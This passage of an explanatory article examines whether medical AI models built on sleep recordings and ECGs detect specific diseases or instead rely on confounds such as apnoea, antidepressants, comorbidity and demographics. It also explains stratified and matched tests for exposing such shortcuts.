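Whether a detector should ignore muscle activity in people on antidepressants is less clear. El Ahdab and colleagues cite evidence that the drugs may reveal REM sleep behavior disorder (RBD) that is already developing, since some patients with antidepressant-related RBD also have a poor sense of smell and other signs of early brain disease. Depression can also precede Parkinson's by years. If the drug reveals early disease in some patients and only disturbs muscle control in others, a detector that ignored all of the drug's effect would miss some people with the disease. Following patients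 after they stop the drug would help distinguish the two groups.

### False alarms from automated detectors

Automated detectors for RBD mainly use muscle signals, video or wrist movement. Antidepressants affect muscle-based detectors most, because the drugs change the muscle activity these detectors measure. Detectors based on movement may be less affected, because muscle activity does not always produce visible movement, as *Comparison of EMG, Video, and Actigraphy Signals for Detecting Motor Activity* notes. But apnoea affects them more, because it makes people move as they rouse.

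A muscle detector has to find REM sleep before it can measure muscle activity there, and RBD makes REM sleep harder to find. The chin-only method in *Automatic sleep staging and atonia detection in RBD using single-channel chin EMG* found a median of 84% of REM sleep in people with RBD, significantly less than in controls. Human scorers also leave out the moments around breathing events, which a detector with no breathing signal cannot do.

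Video detectors have had the most relevant tests, because researchers compared people who had RBD to patients with other sleep disorders. Short movements are the useful cue. According to Cesari and colleagues' 2025 review, people with RBD make brief jerks throughout REM sleep, independently of arousals from breathing events. In one study, leg movements of under two seconds were about five times as frequent in people with RBD as in patients with other sleep disorders. *Improved automatic identification of isolated rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder* (Cesari, Ruzicka and colleagues, 2023) tested a 3D camera on 53 people with RBD and 128 without it, 89 of whom had disorders that doctors can mistake for RBD. These video systems use simple models of a few movement measures, not deep networks.

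| Method | People without RBD | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three questionnaires | New patients at two sleep laboratories | 33–52% |
| Innsbruck questionnaire | People with apnoea and abnormal behaviour at night | 33% |
| 3D video of the legs | 64 patients with various sleep disorders | At most about 16% |
| 3D video of the whole body | 128 people, 89 with possible mimics | At most about 19% |
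| Ordinary clinic video | 91 controls | At most about 15% |

*The video studies give overall accuracy, so their upper limits assume that every error was a false positive.*

The mix of controls can change these rates a great deal. In the Turkish study, the Innsbruck questionnaire's AUROC was 0.99 for separating RBD from apnoea without abnormal behaviour, but 0.79 when the apnoea involved abnormal behaviour. The 3D camera's false-positive rate could also depend on the controls. If all of its false positives had been among the 89 people with possible mimics, the rate in that group would have been about 27%.

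Home devices may also perform differently between settings. *Home-Based REM Sleep Without Atonia in Patients with Parkinson's Disease* cites a separate validation study in people with Parkinson's and healthy controls, which found a false-positive rate for detecting muscle activity in REM sleep of 42% in the sleep laboratory and 11% at home. These rates are for detecting muscle activity, not RBD, and do not show how many false positives were due to apnoea or antidepressants.

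Wrist sensors are the cheapest option for screening large numbers of people, but the least tested against mimics. Bertram, Ophey and colleagues (2026), in *ActiTect*, trained boosted decision trees, a simpler type of classifier, on movement features from 55 people with RBD and 23 healthy controls. The AUROC was 0.95 in cross-validation, 0.86 in new people at the same site, 0.84 in a cohort from Oxford and 0.94 in one from Denmark. The controls were all healthy, except for a few people in the Danish cohort who had Parkinson's but no RBD. None of the main cohorts had a comparison group with apnoea, so good results at several sites do not rule out that the classifier would flag people who move because of apnoea. Cesari and colleagues list a comparison with apnoea among the tests that wrist sensors still need.

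Even a low false-positive rate would matter in screening. By the estimates above, about 500 of 1,000 men would have moderate or severe apnoea and about ten would have RBD. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the men with apnoea would produce 25 false alarms from them alone, more than twice the number of real cases. None of the figures in this section gives a separate false-positive rate for people on antidepressants, although researchers who recorded medication could easily calculate one.

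### Detecting RBD in people with depression

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal AI for predicting comorbid REM sleep behavior disorder*, trained a deep network to recognise RBD in people with major depression from smartphone videos of them reading and talking. The labels came from polysomnography, but the network received no sleep signals as input. All 31 participants had depression, so the network could not succeed by detecting depression. They report that medication use was similar in participants with and without RBD, although they could not reliably verify doses or how long people had taken their drugs.

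The AUROC was 0.83 when all of a person's clips were kept in the same part of the data. The network flagged 17 of the 19 people with RBD and 4 of the 12 without it, a false-positive rate of 33% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 65%). The study had no comparison group with depression and apnoea, so it does not show whether the network responds to RBD in particular or to poor sleep in general.

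Sex is another possible shortcut. Eleven of the 19 people with RBD were men, compared with 3 of the 12 without it. A rule that flagged every man would have an AUROC of 0.66. Voice pitch, which differs between men and women, was among the most influential features in a simpler model that Fan and colleagues used to look for explanations. Sex is unlikely to account for the whole result, because voice alone gave an accuracy of 78% in a second group of 26 patients with a more even split of men and women. But both groups are too small to measure how much sex contributed.

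### SleepFM and the prediction of many diseases

Some newer networks predict many diseases from one night of sleep. The best known is SleepFM, the predecessor of SleepFM-2. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than 585,000 hours of polysomnography from about 65,000 people. The network first learned, without using diagnoses, to match brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals from the same five minutes of a recording. They then trained a smaller network to use the resulting representation, together with age and sex, to predict when patients at Stanford's sleep clinic would first receive each of 1,041 diagnoses.

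In 5,019 patients held out of training, both the C-index and the AUROC over six years were at least 0.75 for 130 conditions. The AUROC was 0.93 for Parkinson's disease, 0.87 for dementia and 0.81 for stroke. Thapa and colleagues excluded earlier diagnoses with the same seven-day limit they later used for SleepFM-2.

They compared SleepFM with two baselines. One used only age, sex, body mass index and race or ethnicity. The other had the same design as SleepFM and, like it, used age and sex, but it learned directly from the raw signals without the first stage of training.

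| Type of disease | Demographic baseline | Raw-signal baseline | SleepFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Mental | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Circulatory | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Respiratory | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Cancers | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

*Average AUROC over six years.*

The recordings clearly add information beyond basic demographics, but the table also shows how much demographics contribute. SleepFM's AUROC for prostate cancer was 0.90, which Thapa and colleagues relate to research linking sleep and cancer. Sex alone explains much of that AUROC. If half of the people without prostate cancer are women, a model given only a person's sex has an AUROC of 0.75, and adding age would raise it further. Removing age and sex from the input would not eliminate their influence, because SleepFM's representation predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.86 and age to within about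 seven years on average.

SleepFM's representation also contains information about apnoea. With a small added network, it distinguished people with at least 15 breathing events an hour from the rest with 87% accuracy. The demographic baseline leaves out apnoea severity, medication and existing illnesses, so the comparison does not show how much SleepFM adds to what a sleep clinic already knows. A patient on an SSRI, for instance, may have late REM sleep and also a higher chance of a later psychiatric diagnosis. SleepFM may use such traces of drugs, though nobody has shown that it does. Mirzazadeh and colleagues showed that a network can detect antidepressants from one night of sleep, and its scores for SSRIs and SNRIs changed little with apnoea severity.

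### The effect of sleep-clinic referral

Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that doctors had referred most of their participants for a sleep study. Referral can create associations like those in the earlier example of apnoea and insomnia. Most people go to a sleep clinic because of suspected apnoea, so a patient who turns out to breathe normally is more likely to have come for another reason, such as acting out dreams, which may point to Parkinson's. Normal breathing could then become a cue for Parkinson's among clinic patients, even though it doesn't indicate the disease in the general population.

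The Sleep Heart Health Study provides a partial check, because its participants came from the community. Thapa and colleagues trained SleepFM's final stage on 3,291 of them and tested it on 2,000 others, with an AUROC of 0.82 for stroke and 0.85 for heart failure. This shows that the representation is useful outside a clinic, but not that predictions learned from Stanford's patients would carry over. The test covered only six cardiovascular outcomes and did not include Parkinson's or dementia.

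### The Cleveland Clinic's risk groups

Bilal, Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes*, took more account of apnoea and other illnesses. They trained a transformer on about 9,200 sleep studies from the Cleveland Clinic to recognise sleep stages, breathing events and drops in oxygen. They then sorted patients into five groups by the similarity of the transformer's internal representations, without using information about later illness, and compared the groups' outcomes over an average of about five years.

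The table compares death rates in the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups. A hazard ratio of 2 means that people in the highest-risk group died at twice the rate of people in the lowest-risk group.

| Adjustment | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.83 | 3.60–6.50 |
| Age, gender and body mass index | 2.73 | 2.02–3.69 |
| The same, plus six existing illnesses | 2.16 | 1.59–2.95 |
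| The same, plus breathing events per hour | 2.38 | 1.73–3.28 |
| As in the third row, without patients prescribed airway-pressure treatment | 1.76 | 1.12–2.78 |

Demographics and existing illnesses account for about half of the original association on a logarithmic scale. The number of breathing events accounts for none of the rest, since adjusting for it raised the ratio slightly. Apnoea severity categories based on this number did not predict death either.

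The groups may still depend on apnoea. Adjusting for the number of events can leave other effects of apnoea in place, because the count ignores how long each event lasts and how far the oxygen level falls, and the network had learned to recognise drops in oxygen. Bilal and colleagues also found that blanking out the EEG or ECG moved many patients to a different group, which shows that the groups depend on more than breathing. But apnoea also affects the EEG and ECG.

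A single measure of how often patients switched between sleep stages reproduced a simpler, two-group sorting with more than 90% accuracy, which gives a clue to what the network was detecting. Apnoea, pain, drugs and many illnesses can all fragment sleep. Bilal and colleagues had no systematic records of medication, so they could not test whether people on sedatives or antidepressants were concentrated in the high-risk group.

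### Cognitive impairment and the choice of controls

In *Deep Learning of Multimodal Features Derived from Raw Polysomnography*, Saini, Thanaviratananich and Araujo describe a deep network for a narrower task, predicting a diagnosis of cognitive impairment one to six years after a sleep study. They built it for a 2026 competition with training data from 6,600 patients, 498 of whom later received the diagnosis. Its inputs were computed features, including breathing events, oxygen levels, EEG power and heart-rate variability.

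The network's AUROC was 0.76 overall but 0.70 when the competition's organisers compared only people whose ages were within two years of each other. About a quarter of the network's advantage over chance therefore came from differences in age. They did not make the same comparison for apnoea or medication.

Two analyses of the features give different impressions of how much apnoea mattered. One estimated each feature's contribution to the network's output and ranked events such as breathing pauses, arousals and limb movements highest. In the other, Saini and colleagues removed one type of signal at a time and retrained the network. Removing the EEG lowered the age-matched AUROC from 0.67 to 0.55, while removing any other signal changed it much less. The results are compatible, because the network may use breathing events when they are available and recover similar information from the EEG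 or oxygen signal when they are not. Removing a feature therefore does not show that the network can no longer use the confound.

The EEG result does not rule out medication as an explanation either. Saini and colleagues cite research linking late and reduced REM sleep to later dementia, and most antidepressants cause both changes. People in the early stages of dementia may also be more likely to take antidepressants, so the drugs could account for part of the association.

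The definition of a control may have introduced another cue. People counted as unimpaired only if they had at least six years of later medical visits, while a case could receive the diagnosis after one year. Anyone who died within six years without a diagnosis therefore could not be a control, but someone who died soon after a diagnosis could still be a case. Signs of frailty or serious illness could help a network distinguish the groups even if those signs were unrelated to cognition. Saini and colleagues mention only that the rule may favour people with steady access to healthcare.

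### When apnoea is a valid cue

Whether a model should use apnoea depends on the model's purpose, as with the trace of a drug. If a clinic wants to predict which patients are likely to have a stroke, apnoea is a reasonable cue, because people with apnoea have more strokes. The prediction can be useful even if obesity explains part of the association. Cleveland Clinic's *AI Model Stratifies Sleep-Based Risk and Clinical Outcomes* (2026) describes such a use, in which doctors would refer high-risk patients to a cardiologist or neurologist.

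A risk score developed in a sleep clinic may fail in the general population, because clinic patients with normal breathing have come for some other complaint. It may also become less accurate if more patients start using CPAP, since treatment can change later recordings or the risk itself. A score that mostly reflects age, weight and apnoea adds little for a doctor who already knows them.

Detecting a specific disease is more demanding. A neurologist who wants to know whether a patient has RBD needs a model that can distinguish it from apnoea, even though the two often occur together. A high AUROC for future Parkinson's does not show that a model can do this. SleepFM's prediction could be based on the muscle activity of early RBD, but also on the effects of antidepressants, the reason for referral or general frailty. Experts had already scored breathing events in Stanford's recordings, so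 researchers could calculate a separate AUROC for patients with fewer than five events an hour without collecting new data, although few of these patients may have later developed Parkinson's.

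## Heart recordings: one disease, or general ill health?

A network that predicts many diseases from one recording may be using largely the same signal for all of them. SleepFM-2 seemed to do this, since a single component accounted for over half of the variation in its predicted risks. Researchers have examined this possibility more closely with ECGs, because hospitals hold millions of them linked to diagnoses and companies already sell networks for detecting particular heart diseases.

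### Testing one output against every diagnosis

Most evaluations compare a model's output only with the disease it is meant to detect. A phenome-wide association study (PheWAS) compares it with a wide range of diagnoses in the patients' records. Geneticists devised the method to find which illnesses are associated with a single genetic variant. In the ECG version, the model's output replaces the variant.

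In *Phenotypic Selectivity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography*, a 2025 study led from Yale, Croon and colleagues applied this method to five ECG models. Four are each designed to detect one condition: weak pumping by the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber), a narrowed aortic valve, a leaking mitral valve or thickened heart muscle. The fifth is designed to detect structural heart disease of any kind. The researchers took one randomly chosen ECG from each of 233,689 people and estimated how strongly each model's output was associated with each diagnosis a person already had, and with heart diseases that appeared later. Each model's associations make up its profile. If two models for different diseases have nearly the same profile, their outputs carry much the same information about a patient's health.

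The preprint, *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction*, gives the main results. Each output was associated with its target disease, but its associations with many other heart diseases were about as strong or stronger. The outputs' profiles of disease associations correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A model that predicts sex served as a control, and its associations did not cluster around heart disease. Six experimental models for conditions outside the heart did not share a profile either, so the method does not produce similar profiles for all ECG models.

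The five models' outputs are better described as signs of some kind of heart disease than as signs of a single disease or of general ill health. The odds that a diagnosis was associated with a model's output were 2.2 to 4.4 times as high for cardiovascular diagnoses as for others.

Some of the similarity must come from the patients, because heart diseases often occur together. Even a perfect detector of weak pumping would be associated with leaking valves, atrial fibrillation and blocked arteries. The model for structural disease also overlaps with the other four by design, which may explain some of the highest correlations.

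Errors in hospital diagnosis codes may also have made the target diseases look less distinctive than they are. In *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram*, Hughes, Theurer and colleagues (2025) detected heart failure with weak pumping at an AUROC of 0.87 using diagnosis codes as labels. The same group had reached 0.94 using labels from heart ultrasound. Profiles of the ultrasound-confirmed diseases themselves would show how much of the similarity comes from the models.

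### Four outputs that detect 35 diseases

Hughes and colleagues trained a deep network, PheWASNet, to detect 1,243 conditions at once. They trained it separately at two Californian medical centres, Stanford and Cedars-Sinai, and looked for conditions it detected well at both. After they removed heart diseases and near-duplicates, 37 conditions remained, including sepsis, cirrhosis and leukaemia.

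They then used the network's output for one disease to detect another. The output for respiratory failure detected sepsis with an AUROC of 0.84, the same as the output for sepsis itself. Four outputs were enough to detect 35 of the 37 conditions with an AUROC within 0.05 of that of each condition's own output. These were the outputs for respiratory failure, kidney failure, chronic liver disease and neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells).

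Patients who had both diseases account for only part of this. Of the ECGs from people with septicaemia, 28% came from people also diagnosed with respiratory failure. A fast heartbeat is a simpler explanation, since many acute illnesses cause one. Heart rate alone had an AUROC of 0.71 for each of sepsis, respiratory insufficiency and neutropenia.

Treatment may contribute to the result for neutropenia. Chemotherapy is a common cause of the condition, and some chemotherapy drugs damage the heart. Hughes and colleagues compared the network with factors including age, body mass index and standard ECG measurements, but not with treatment, so this is only a possibility.

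PheWASNet detected menstrual disorders with an AUROC of 0.84, but it almost certainly relied on a demographic shortcut. Patients with this diagnosis were 41 years old on average, compared with 62 for everyone else, and age alone had an AUROC of 0.82. A simple model using age, sex and a few other personal details reached 0.92.

Hughes and colleagues checked whether PheWASNet was only measuring overall health by comparing it with an existing ECG score for the long-term risk of dying from heart disease. PheWASNet's AUROC was 0.094 higher on average, so it had learned more than that score captures. But a long-term risk score is a poor measure of how ill someone is today, so the network may still have been detecting acute illness in general.

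### Blood tests and the severity of illness

In *ECG-LabWAS*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the links among a network's predicted blood test results with the links among the true results. They started from ECGFounder, a deep network pretrained on 10.8 million ECGs, and trained it further on data from emergency patients at Stanford to predict 50 blood tests from a single ECG lead. They tested it mainly on data from 115,921 patients of a hospital in Boston.

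Most tests can be abnormally high or low, which gave 89 abnormalities. The network met the researchers' criteria in both hospitals for 33 of them. In Boston, the AUROC was 0.84 for raised NT-proBNP, a protein fragment released by a strained heart, and 0.71 for low potassium. The average across the 33 was 0.675.

For each pair of abnormalities, Liu and colleagues calculated φ (phi), a correlation for yes-or-no variables that is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The researchers set the network's thresholds so that it flagged each abnormality as often as it occurred. In Boston, the average size of φ was 0.12 for the laboratory results and 0.25 for the predictions.

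The difference was especially large for two largely unrelated abnormalities, red blood cells of uneven size and a high anion gap (usually a sign of too much acid in the blood). Their φ was 0.07 in the laboratory results and 0.59 in the predictions. Given how common each abnormality was in that hospital, this means that about 35% of patients with uneven red cells also had a high anion gap, but the network predicted one for about 75% of the patients it flagged for uneven red cells.

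Some real links were also weaker in the network's predictions. Low sodium and low chloride often occur together because the body handles the two as salt, but their φ was 0.53 in the laboratory results and only 0.25 in the predictions.

A single component accounted for 59% of the variation in the network's 33 scores. Liu and colleagues think it reflects how ill a patient is, and their data on deaths support this. They combined the network's predictions for two blood tests, one for inflammation and one for the protein albumin, into a version of an established prognostic score. This score agreed with the laboratory version in only 50% of ECGs, but it was still associated with death in hospital, which occurred in 7.7% of patients with the highest score and 1.6% of those with the lowest. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of death were still about five times as high in the highest-scoring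 group as in the lowest.

Predictions can be more closely correlated than the abnormalities themselves even when nothing went wrong in training. Suppose two abnormalities both become more common as patients get sicker but are otherwise unrelated, and the ECG shows only how sick a patient is. The best possible prediction for either abnormality then ranks patients by sickness, so the two predictions always rise and fall together, while the abnormalities often occur separately. More data or a larger network would not help, because the ECG lacks the information needed to tell the two abnormalities apart.

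For some tests, the ECG does contain that information. The network's score for low potassium detected low potassium better than any of its other scores, with an AUROC 0.074 higher than the next best. This makes sense biologically, because potassium directly affects how heart cells reset after each beat. The ECG also contained a signal for raised troponin, a sign of damaged heart muscle, that was separate from creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The AUROC for raised troponin was 0.71 in patients with normal creatinine and 0.67 in patients with raised creatinine.

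The score for low chloride detected low sodium better than the low-sodium score did. Among patients who all had low chloride, the AUROC for low sodium was 0.557, close to chance. Overall, the score for a given abnormality was the best at detecting it in 19 of the 33 cases.

### AnyECG and patterns of comorbidity

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnyECG*, are more optimistic about what such networks can distinguish. Their team overlaps with the ECG-LabWAS team, and their network also started from ECGFounder. The network covers 1,172 diagnoses and had an AUROC above 0.7 for 306 of them, including 0.94 for hyperparathyroidism (overactive glands that regulate calcium) and 0.82 for Crohn's disease. Li and colleagues report that it robustly detects patterns of comorbidity and see it as a possible whole-body diagnostic tool.

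A network with separate information about each disease should reproduce the pattern of which diseases occur together, but a network dominated by one shared signal can also reproduce it. In ECG-LabWAS, the pattern of links among the predictions correlated at 0.72 with the pattern among the laboratory results, even though the links among the predictions were twice as strong. To support a claim of specificity, a study therefore needs to compare the strength of the links as well as their pattern.

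A high AUROC for a single disease does not show whether a model detects that disease or another condition that often accompanies it. Hyperparathyroidism can raise blood calcium, which shortens the QT interval, so an ECG may show the disease directly. But in many patients, kidney failure makes the parathyroid glands overactive, and PheWASNet detected end-stage kidney disease with an AUROC of 0.83, so AnyECG could be detecting the kidney disease instead. Testing AnyECG only on people with kidney failure would show whether it can tell which of them have overactive glands.

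### False alarms in people with other heart problems

Networks that detect weak pumping have had the most testing in people with other heart conditions. Doctors use ultrasound to measure the ejection fraction, the share of the left ventricle's blood that each beat pumps out. In *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) trained a deep network at one Korean hospital to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or less. They tested it on 52,787 patients at another, where its AUROC was 0.947 and its specificity 84.7%.

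It did much worse in patients with left bundle branch block. In this condition, the fibres that carry the electrical signal to the left ventricle fail, so the ventricle contracts late and the spike on the ECG widens.

| Patients | Number | With weak pumping | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm | 46,763 | 4.3% | 0.956 | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 3,280 | 9.9% | 0.906 | 92.6% | 70.6% |
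| Coronary (ischaemic) heart disease | 3,098 | 16.0% | 0.868 | 93.4% | 59.6% |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 4,963 | 8.6% | 0.875 | 94.4% | 57.8% |
| Left bundle branch block | 553 | 39.8% | 0.859 | 99.1% | 21.9% |

*The groups overlap.*

The network wrongly flagged about 260 of the 333 people who had the block but not weak pumping. Atrial fibrillation produced far more false alarms in total because it is more common. People with atrial fibrillation or flutter made up 9% of those without weak pumping but accounted for about a quarter of the false alarms.

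Other networks have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Harmon and colleagues, in which specificity was 36.4% with left bundle branch block and 74.5% with atrial fibrillation. In *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* (2025), specificity was 78.3% overall but 28.2% with left bundle branch block, 50.0% with permanent atrial fibrillation and 41.1% with a pacemaker. The last three figures come from small groups of at most 278 recordings.

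Lee and colleagues attribute the false alarms to confounding. Both conditions are more common in people with weak pumping, so a network can learn to treat them as evidence of weak pumping. The researchers had pretrained their network to recognise 46 ECG findings, including these two, so it could detect both. The results fit this explanation. Sensitivity rose to 99.1% among people with the block, whereas the network should have missed more cases if the block merely hid the signs of weak pumping. Scores had evidently shifted upwards for nearly everyone with the block.

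Still, the network detected more than the block. Among people who all had the block, it usually ranked those with weak pumping above those without (AUROC 0.859). Some of the people it wrongly flagged may also have had an ejection fraction just above 40%. The evidence suggests that the network used the block as one cue among several, but nobody has shown this by changing only that cue.

Raising the score for people with left bundle branch block is also partly reasonable, since 39.8% of them had weak pumping. When the network flagged someone with the block, it was right 45.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% for people in normal rhythm. Atrial fibrillation is harder to defend as a cue. Weak pumping was twice as common in people with atrial fibrillation as in people in normal rhythm, but only 17.4% of the network's flags in that group were correct.

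Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the network up to three of a patient's earlier ejection fractions, along with its own scores for the matching ECGs. On later recordings, the AUROC rose from 0.819 to 0.872 in left bundle branch block and from 0.869 to 0.926 in atrial fibrillation. The reported rise in specificity in left bundle branch block, from 18.4% to 61.4%, probably exaggerates the gain. The original network's specificity is 76.3% for all patients in one table, but 73.3% for younger and 66.6% for older patients in another, which is impossible unless the two tables used different thresholds.

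### The missing tests for heart drugs

Few studies test whether ECG disease models perform differently in patients who take heart drugs. Lee and colleagues report results for 19 subgroups defined by age, sex, illness and ECG findings, but none defined by medication. The subgroups in the stethoscope study cover rhythm and conduction problems, pacemakers, age, sex and race.

This is a serious gap because doctors prescribe beta-blockers and digoxin for both heart failure and atrial fibrillation, and both drugs visibly change the ECG. A network that used these changes as a sign of weak pumping would raise false alarms in people who take the drugs for atrial fibrillation but have a normal ejection fraction. This could explain some of the false alarms that Lee and colleagues found, but without results by drug it is only a possibility.

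Their test hospital had 4,535 patients with atrial fibrillation or flutter but without weak pumping. If its records include prescriptions, researchers could compare false-alarm rates between patients who took digoxin and those who didn't. They would need to compare patients with similar ejection fractions, since doctors tend to reserve digoxin for sicker patients. The Boston ECGs that Liu and colleagues used come with medication records, so a similar check is possible for many of the diseases coded there.

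### A failed diagnosis or a useful warning

Croon and colleagues conclude that these models work better as broad markers of heart disease than as yes-or-no tests for one condition. Screening results suggest both descriptions have some truth. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (2026) reports a commercial-style test of 13,960 patients at four American sites, in which 30.5% of the people flagged for weak pumping had it, compared with 1.6% of those not flagged. More than two-thirds of the flags were therefore wrong, but flagged people were about 19 times as likely to have weak pumping as those not flagged, which makes the flag useful for deciding who should have an ultrasound.

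Some of the apparent errors may also be early warnings. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review, describes earlier work in which a network flagged some people whose hearts pumped normally, and those people were more likely to develop weak pumping later. Either early signs of the target disease or a shared signal of heart disease would produce this result.

Ultrasound measurements suggest that the outputs reflect the state of the heart. *Associations Between Echocardiographic Traits and AI–ECG Predictions of Heart Failure* (Stenhede, Orstad and colleagues, 2026) compared a network's scores with the ultrasound results of 8,147 patients at a Norwegian hospital. The strongest correlation, 0.57, was with strain, which measures how much the heart muscle shortens as it contracts. The correlation with strain was still 0.37 among patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%, so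 the network also responded to problems that the ejection fraction misses.

These correlations were not adjusted for age, which affects both the ECG and the heart muscle. The scores were generally higher at an American hospital for the same ultrasound measurements, so a threshold chosen in Norway would flag more people at the American hospital.

Genetics can help separate heart function from some later influences, because illness and medication do not change the genes a person inherits. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2026) reports genetic correlations of 0.34 to 0.62 between a network's estimates and measurements of the left atrium from heart scans, so the estimates and measurements share some inherited causes. But these could include genes that affect body weight or blood pressure, and the estimates and measurements had different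 genetic correlations with such risk factors.

A broad marker from the ECG, like a risk score from a sleep recording, is worth using only if it improves on what the doctor already knows. It also cannot guide decisions that depend on which disease the patient has, such as whether to replace a valve.

Presenting a broad marker as several separate tests can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a report on one ECG lists positive results for weak pumping, a narrowed aortic valve and a leaking mitral valve. A doctor could easily take these as three findings that support one another, but if the models respond largely to the same signal, they are little more than one finding. The patient would then need an ultrasound scan to show which disease, if any, is present.

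## Stratified and matched tests

Researchers can investigate several subgroup questions left open in earlier sections, such as whether an ECG network raises more false alarms in people on digoxin, using only the model's scores and a record of which patients had the confounding drug or condition. They don't need to retrain the model or look inside it.

Researchers first list the clinical confounds that could plausibly affect the recording, ideally with a clinician's help and before seeing any results. They then train a simple model, such as logistic regression, to predict the label from those confounds alone. This confound-only baseline shows how well a network could do if it detected nothing but the confounds. Next, they calculate the network's performance within each stratum, meaning a group of people who share the same value of a confound, such as everyone on an SSRI. Finally, they test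 the network on cases and controls matched for several confounds at once.

The earlier model that detects only a drug has an AUROC of 0.85, the same as its baseline, the drug record. Equal AUROCs are a warning sign but not proof of a shortcut, because a network could also reach 0.85 by detecting the disease. A more informative test is to add the network's score to the baseline and see whether the combination predicts the label better. In this example it would not, because the score adds no information to the drug record.

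### AUROC within a stratum

Let *S*₁ be the score of a random case and *S*₀ the score of a random control, both from stratum *c*. The AUROC in that stratum is

AUROC(*c*) = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ P(*S*₁ = *S*₀)

If the stratum has *n*₁(*c*) cases and *n*₀(*c*) controls, it contains *n*₁(*c*) × *n*₀(*c*) case-control pairs. Weighting each stratum by its number of pairs gives a single figure:

stratified AUROC = Σ *n*₁(*c*) *n*₀(*c*) AUROC(*c*) / Σ *n*₁(*c*) *n*₀(*c*)

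The drug example has a million case-control pairs. Both people take the drug in 80,000 of them (800 × 100), and neither does in 180,000 (200 × 900). The model gives both people in each of these pairs the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 within each treatment group and 0.5 overall after stratification. Its pooled AUROC reaches 0.85 because of the other 740,000 pairs, in which only one person takes the drug.

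This calculation requires treated cases, untreated cases, treated controls and untreated controls. The epilepsy sleep study described earlier had only treated cases and untreated controls, so neither the treated nor the untreated stratum contained a case-control pair.

A small group makes the estimate imprecise even if the other three are large. If the true AUROC is 0.5 and there are no ties, the measured AUROC has a standard deviation of √((*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12 *n*₁ *n*₀)). With 800 treated cases and 100 treated controls, this is 0.03. With ten treated controls it is 0.09, so a model that cannot detect the disease could easily score anywhere from 0.32 to 0.68. Doubling the number of treated cases would barely narrow that range.

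### Why similar results across subgroups can mislead

A model can be similarly accurate in treated and untreated people even if it uses only the drug. The drug-only model flags all 900 treated people, of whom 800 are cases, so it is correct for 89% of them. It flags none of the 1,100 untreated people, of whom 900 are controls, so it is correct for 82% of them. These figures reflect only how common the disease is in each group.

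Equal AUROCs can mislead too. Suppose a second model detects both the disease and the drug. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the four groups. The disease raises the average score by 0.5 and the drug by 1.5. The table compares the two models, including on a matched test set of 300 cases and 300 controls, where 100 of the cases and 100 of the controls are treated.

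| AUROC | Model that detects only the drug | Model that detects both |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Treated people | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Untreated people | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Matched test set | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Most of the second model's apparent ability comes from the drug, as the drop from 0.83 to 0.64 shows. Comparing treated and untreated people would miss this, because the model does equally well in both groups. At a threshold of 1, the model would flag 16% of untreated controls but 69% of treated ones. The AUROC within a single stratum does not reflect this difference, because a drug that raises everyone's score equally leaves their ranking unchanged. Researchers therefore also need to report sensitivity and specificity in each stratum, at the threshold that doctors would use. The ECG network with a specificity of only 22% in left bundle branch block still had an AUROC of 0.86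 in that group.

AUROC can be lower within strata than overall even if the model did not use the confound. For example, untreated patients may have milder disease, which is harder for any model to detect.

### Hip fractures and hospital routines

*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) applied most of this procedure to 23,557 hip X-rays from a New York health system. The data included five patient variables (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital variables, including the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

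The hospital variables alone predicted a fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the patient variables and 0.78 for the X-ray. A model could also predict all 19 variables from the X-ray to some extent, including the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00 and priority orders with an AUROC of 0.79.

The researchers then compared the 207 test X-rays with a fracture to about 200 X-rays without one, which they chose in four different ways.

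| How they chose the controls | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Matched on age and gender | 0.76 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 0.62–0.72 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 0.46–0.58 |

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model's predictive ability came mainly from the patient and hospital variables. The model would have seemed sound if they had matched only on age and gender.

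The model's design made this outcome more likely. The researchers used a deep network pretrained on everyday photographs, condensed its 2,048 features into ten components and fitted a logistic regression to those. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten components, so the components may have retained little information about the fracture. The images were also only 299 pixels wide.

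The researchers repeated the matching with an earlier deep network by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, which zoomed in on the hip joint at a higher resolution. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. This was an easier test, because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on and they had weaker links to fractures. Still, the contrast with the New York model suggests that the shortcut depended on that model's data and design.

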